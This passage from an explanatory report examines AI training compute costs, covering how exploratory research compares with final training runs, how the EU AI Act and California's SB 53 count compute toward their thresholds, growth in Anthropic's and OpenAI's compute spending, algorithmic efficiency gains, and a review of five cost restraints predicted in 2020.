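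MiniMax appears to fit this prediction. Its share was 22.6%, against OpenAI's 9.6%. There is also evidence that it learned from a leader, as Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Z.ai fits less well, because its share of 12.3% was close to OpenAI's even though it also spent far less than OpenAI.

Excluding Hailuo lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, almost exactly Z.ai's, and removes most of the support for the hypothesis. The interval around that figure easily includes OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question, which seems right.

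The final run's share of compute may also be the wrong measure. A follower that saves on exploration can spend the savings on more experiments or train a smaller final model, and either would keep the share low. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final runs, 41 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai. Its final runs cost 15 and 18 times as much as theirs, respectively. The gap in exploration is larger than the gap in final training, as the hypothesis predicts, but for Z.ai the difference is well within the margin of error.

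Moshi is better evidence that knowledge reduces exploration, because its data generator and text model both needed much less exploration than its speech model. The Olmo models are weak evidence against this. Far more was publicly known about training language models when the institute built Olmo 3 than when it began, yet its multiplier more than tripled. But the institute is a research organisation that wants to discover and publish good recipes, so it had reasons to keep experimenting that a company copying a product would lack.

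Followers probably save on exploration, but the company data cannot show how much. For a model as well documented as Olmo 3, the multiplier sets an upper limit on the savings. Someone who repeated the final runs exactly, with the published data, would need $3 million of chip time instead of $17 million, but would spend part of the difference getting the recipe to work on other machines.

### What the legal thresholds count

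Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs can count as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws use a total close to the compute of the final run, so most of the compute described above does not count toward the thresholds.

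The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the EU figure. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and they must include whatever directly updates its parameters. The annex gives examples of both kinds:

| Counts towards the EU threshold | Need not count |
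|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Exploratory research that leads to better training methods |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training models whose weights the developer combines into the final one | Training a teacher model used for distillation |
| | Training reward models |
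| | Evaluations and safety testing |
| | Recomputing activations to save memory |

The European Commission excludes exploratory research from its count of training compute because such research improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". It excludes failed experiments in synthetic data generation for the same reason. But if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, rollouts should count too, including those the developer discards before the update. Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, and every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

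SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, has a much shorter definition of what compute to count. The count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The definition does not mention synthetic data, experiments or failed runs. Rollouts could arguably count as part of reinforcement learning, but the definition does not mention them explicitly.

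Suppose a developer's final run takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and its whole project takes six times as many, or 2.4 × 10²⁵. The project exceeds the EU threshold, but the model does not, as long as generating any private synthetic data adds less than 6 × 10²⁴. This makes sense for a rule about the risks of a model, because a second developer that copied the recipe and trained an identical model would have the same count as the first, even though it had used far less compute overall.

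The treatment of synthetic data is harder to justify on those grounds. Publishing a dataset removes the compute used to generate it from the EU count, even though the model trained on it is the same. The Commission's reason is that once such data is public, developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

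## Why spending rises while computation gets cheaper

A dollar bought between six and seven times as much training computation in 2025 as in 2019, yet the leading developers' bills keep growing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. For the part of such a bill that goes into research, growth has three components:

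$$g_S=\frac{g_F\times g_M}{g_E}$$

Each g is an annual growth factor. S is spending on research compute, F is the FLOPs in a typical final run, M is all research compute divided by the compute of one final run, and E is FLOPs per dollar. M rises when developers run more experiments for each model. It also rises when they release more models in a year, because the extra final runs count towards all research compute.

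### Filling in the formula

E is the easiest to estimate. At list price, a dollar bought 8.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs when Google trained T5 in 2019 and 5.4 × 10¹⁷ in the pre-training of Olmo 3 32B, a 6.6-fold gain in about six years, or 1.4-fold a year. An hour on one chip cost about $2 in both cases, so the whole gain came from faster chips.

F is much less certain, because the companies with the largest models rarely publish their training compute. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, Epoch AI assumed ranges for the number of chips and the days of training. The middle of those ranges, with a utilisation of 15 to 35%, gives 1.0 to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, which is 2,400 to 5,700 times as many as T5. The largest runs would then have grown between four- and fivefold a year. At that rate, the price of one large run rises more than threefold a year even though each FLOP gets cheaper.

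The best measurement of how M has changed over time comes from the Allen Institute for AI, where total compute rose from 1.7 times that of the final runs for earlier Olmo models to 5.6 times for Olmo 3. This is a single research institute with modest budgets, so its figures are weak evidence of how fast M is rising at large companies.

| Quantity | Growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per dollar, T5 to Olmo 3 | 1.4× a year | Published FLOPs and chip time, list or assumed prices |
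| FLOPs per final run, T5 to GPT-4.5 | 4–5× a year | Mostly a guess, since OpenAI's chips, days and utilisation are assumptions |
| Total compute relative to final runs, earlier Olmo models to Olmo 3 | 3.3× overall | Measured, at one institute |
| Anthropic's research spending, 2023 to early 2026 | at least 3× a year | A lower bound from company accounts, derived below |

### What the company totals include

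You estimates that total compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending has recently grown faster than that average. Its compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute spending equalled 48% of the second quarter's $11.6 billion revenue, and that the third-quarter bill was $9.9 billion. These figures imply bills of about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second, so the bill nearly tripled between the first and third quarters.

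These totals include the cost of running Claude for customers, so they overstate what Anthropic spent on training. In the first half of 2026, most of the compute went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research and development therefore accounted for at least $4.5 billion in those six months. Even if Anthropic's entire 2023 compute bill went to research, its research spending must have grown about threefold a year or more since then.

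If Anthropic's FLOPs per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, its research FLOPs grew at least 4.2-fold a year. Growth in F and M together must account for this increase. If its final runs doubled in size every year, M would also have to at least double.

Some of the recent increase in spending paid for higher prices rather than more computation. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term ones. If the premium were 50%, it would account for about $1.7 billion of that quarter's spending. Anthropic expects to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term commitments as new data centres open.

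Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That figure presumably covers both research and serving users, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for research compute in 2024.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOPs

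There is some evidence that budgets like these do not lead to enormous final runs. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also published the pre-training losses of Anthropic's models in response to similar figures from OpenAI. The FLOP count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic mentioned in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

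Most of the 2026 Claude models probably took no more compute to train than GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. If the compute used in final runs had kept growing four- or fivefold a year, these models would have taken several times as much.

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the user Vladimir_Nesov says they may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOPs, and uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure for Fable 5.0. Vladimir_Nesov also guesses that a still larger run, planned for January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the largest runs are still growing while the typical released model is not.

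The dollar figures show how small a part of the budget a typical final run could be. At Olmo 3's utilisation of 30% and $2.74 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ FLOPs cost about $257 million. Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026 would have paid for at least 17 such runs. (Anthropic also uses other chips at other prices, so this is only a rough guide.)

Experiments and failed runs probably account for much of the difference, as they did at every developer that has published its figures. Reinforcement learning may account for more of it than one would expect from its FLOPs. In Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning, chips averaged about 1.4% of their peak speed. If a model used a tenth of its 10²⁶ FLOPs at that rate, its final run would cost about $780 million instead of $257 million for the same FLOP count. In the formula, this lowers E. A developer that moves compute from pre-training to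 reinforcement learning can therefore spend much more without training a larger model by the usual measure.

AI models that do research also use compute. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, running the AI models cost more than running the experiments they proposed. Companies may count this compute as research, but it is not part of any final run.

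Most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. McCandlish argues that this threshold misses capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

### The same capability for less money

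Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOPs. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. If A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability changes as

$$\text{cost of a fixed capability}\ \propto\ \frac{1}{A\times E}$$

When A grows sixfold a year and E grows 1.4-fold, the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of 8.4 each year. A model that costs $257 million to train would cost $31 million a year later and $3.6 million after two years.

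Algorithmic efficiency is not a term in the formula for spending, so it reduces a developer's bill only if the developer trains with fewer FLOPs. A company that uses the same number of FLOPs gets a better model for its money, and one that uses more gets a better model still. The cost of matching last year's best model can therefore fall sharply while the company that built it spends more on the next one.

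The sixfold figure is an average over many models, and a particular developer may gain less. Some improvements may shrink with scale, as the speed-up from new optimisers did in Wen and colleagues' tests. Developers who are catching up can also train on the outputs of stronger models, a shortcut unavailable to the developer with the strongest model.

Kaplan attributes the efficiency of recent Claude models to rapid algorithmic progress, and some published numbers support this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, yet it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Pre-training evidently doesn't explain these gains. Radar Digital links them to reinforcement learning, which also takes compute, so the scores alone aren't enough to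 tell how much of the gains came from better methods rather than more computation. Comparisons between companies are even weaker evidence, because the companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from different evaluation set-ups.

### Does efficiency raise demand?

Economists usually explain rising spending on something that is getting cheaper by pointing out that people find more uses for it. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using in more places. Sharir and colleagues described a similar effect in a footnote. They noted that Google had cut the cost of training an image classifier by 38% and the time by a factor of 27, and that shorter training times make it realistic to train larger models, which cost more.

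The argument depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose the price of a given amount of capability falls by a factor k and buyers respond by purchasing kᵉ times as much. Spending then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{k^{e}}{k}=k^{\,e-1}$$

so it rises only if e is greater than 1. With k = 8.4, a threefold rise in spending would require e ≈ 1.5.

But this calculation attributes all of the growth in spending to the fall in price, which is almost certainly wrong, because developers also have far more money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. A company whose revenue grows that fast would probably buy more compute even if the price stayed constant.

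Chip rents are also evidence that growing demand is driving up spending. H100 rents rose 40% in 2026, the same year that Anthropic's bill nearly tripled within two quarters. If buyers were simply responding to cheaper chips, higher rents should have made them buy less. Prices and purchases usually rise together when buyers want more at any given price.

The Jevons argument can still hold, because the relevant price is that of capability, which algorithmic progress can lower even while rents rise. Better models also attract the customers whose revenue pays for the chips, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The cost of running models seems to have followed a similar pattern. *How Amazon, Google, Broadcom, and Anthropic Are Rewriting the Rules* cites an estimate that the price per token falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, while costs keep rising. Efficiency probably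 raises demand, but an e of 1.5 overstates the effect if revenue and competition would have raised spending anyway.

There are also limits on how long spending can grow this fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, well below the growth in Anthropic's or OpenAI's spending. Unless prices keep rising, the two companies can maintain their pace only by taking a larger share of the world's chips every year. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* shows that, by simple extrapolation of current trends, Anthropic would have 9.4 million employees in 2033, more than the entire US technology industry. The same post reports that OpenAI's financial projections assume much slower growth than in the past.

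### The five restraints expected in 2020

Sharir and colleagues expected the cost of training to keep rising, but they listed five developments, from least to most important, that might "help tame this explosion". Their predictions about the two least important were the most accurate, though neither development kept total spending down.

"The Cost of Training NLP Models" expected competition to lower the price of computation. It cited a blog post from Amazon's cloud business that claimed price cuts of up to 73% between 2014 and 2017, equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 a year. From T5 to Olmo 3, FLOPs per dollar grew at a similar rate, about 1.4-fold a year, though not because rental prices fell. This growth was far too small to offset the increase in the size of training runs, which grew by a factor of thousands.

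**Efficient architectures.** The prediction that architectures would become more efficient was right in general, though one of its two examples was poor. Reformer reduces the number of comparisons between tokens, but ALBERT shares layers, which saves parameters but not FLOPs. Mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention have greatly reduced the FLOPs per token, but developers have used much of the saving to train on more text, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash.

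Researchers sometimes trained a model thousands of times so that one lucky run would top a benchmark leaderboard, and Sharir and colleagues hoped this would become less common. This has partly happened, because repeated full runs of the largest models are now too expensive. But developers still compare their models on benchmarks, and they now do their repeated runs on small models and in cheaper stages such as mid-training.

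"The Cost of Training NLP Models" predicted that developers would eventually train on all the useful text in the world. Its price list was for models trained on 15 gigabytes of text, and V4-Flash has since trained on 32 trillion tokens, so the supply has lasted longer than that list might have suggested. Developers also generate text to train on, which added heavily to the cost of Olmo 3. A shortage of human writing could therefore raise the cost of training, at least while generated text remains useful.

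**Structured knowledge.** AI21 Labs thought that statistical learning alone would reach a limit and that models would also need symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and facts. It considered this the most important restraint on costs, but it has limited them the least. Beam, Olmo 3 and the DeepSeek models are still neural networks trained on trillions of tokens. Explicit rules are used in reinforcement learning, where a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a model's code, but there they let developers use more compute, because training can continue for as long as the program can score the model's answers.

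All five restraints were economic or technical, not deliberate limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after improving their ability to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, including that developers might do more reinforcement learning instead. Because reinforcement learning gets so few FLOPs out of each chip-hour, limiting pre-training alone could raise the total bill.
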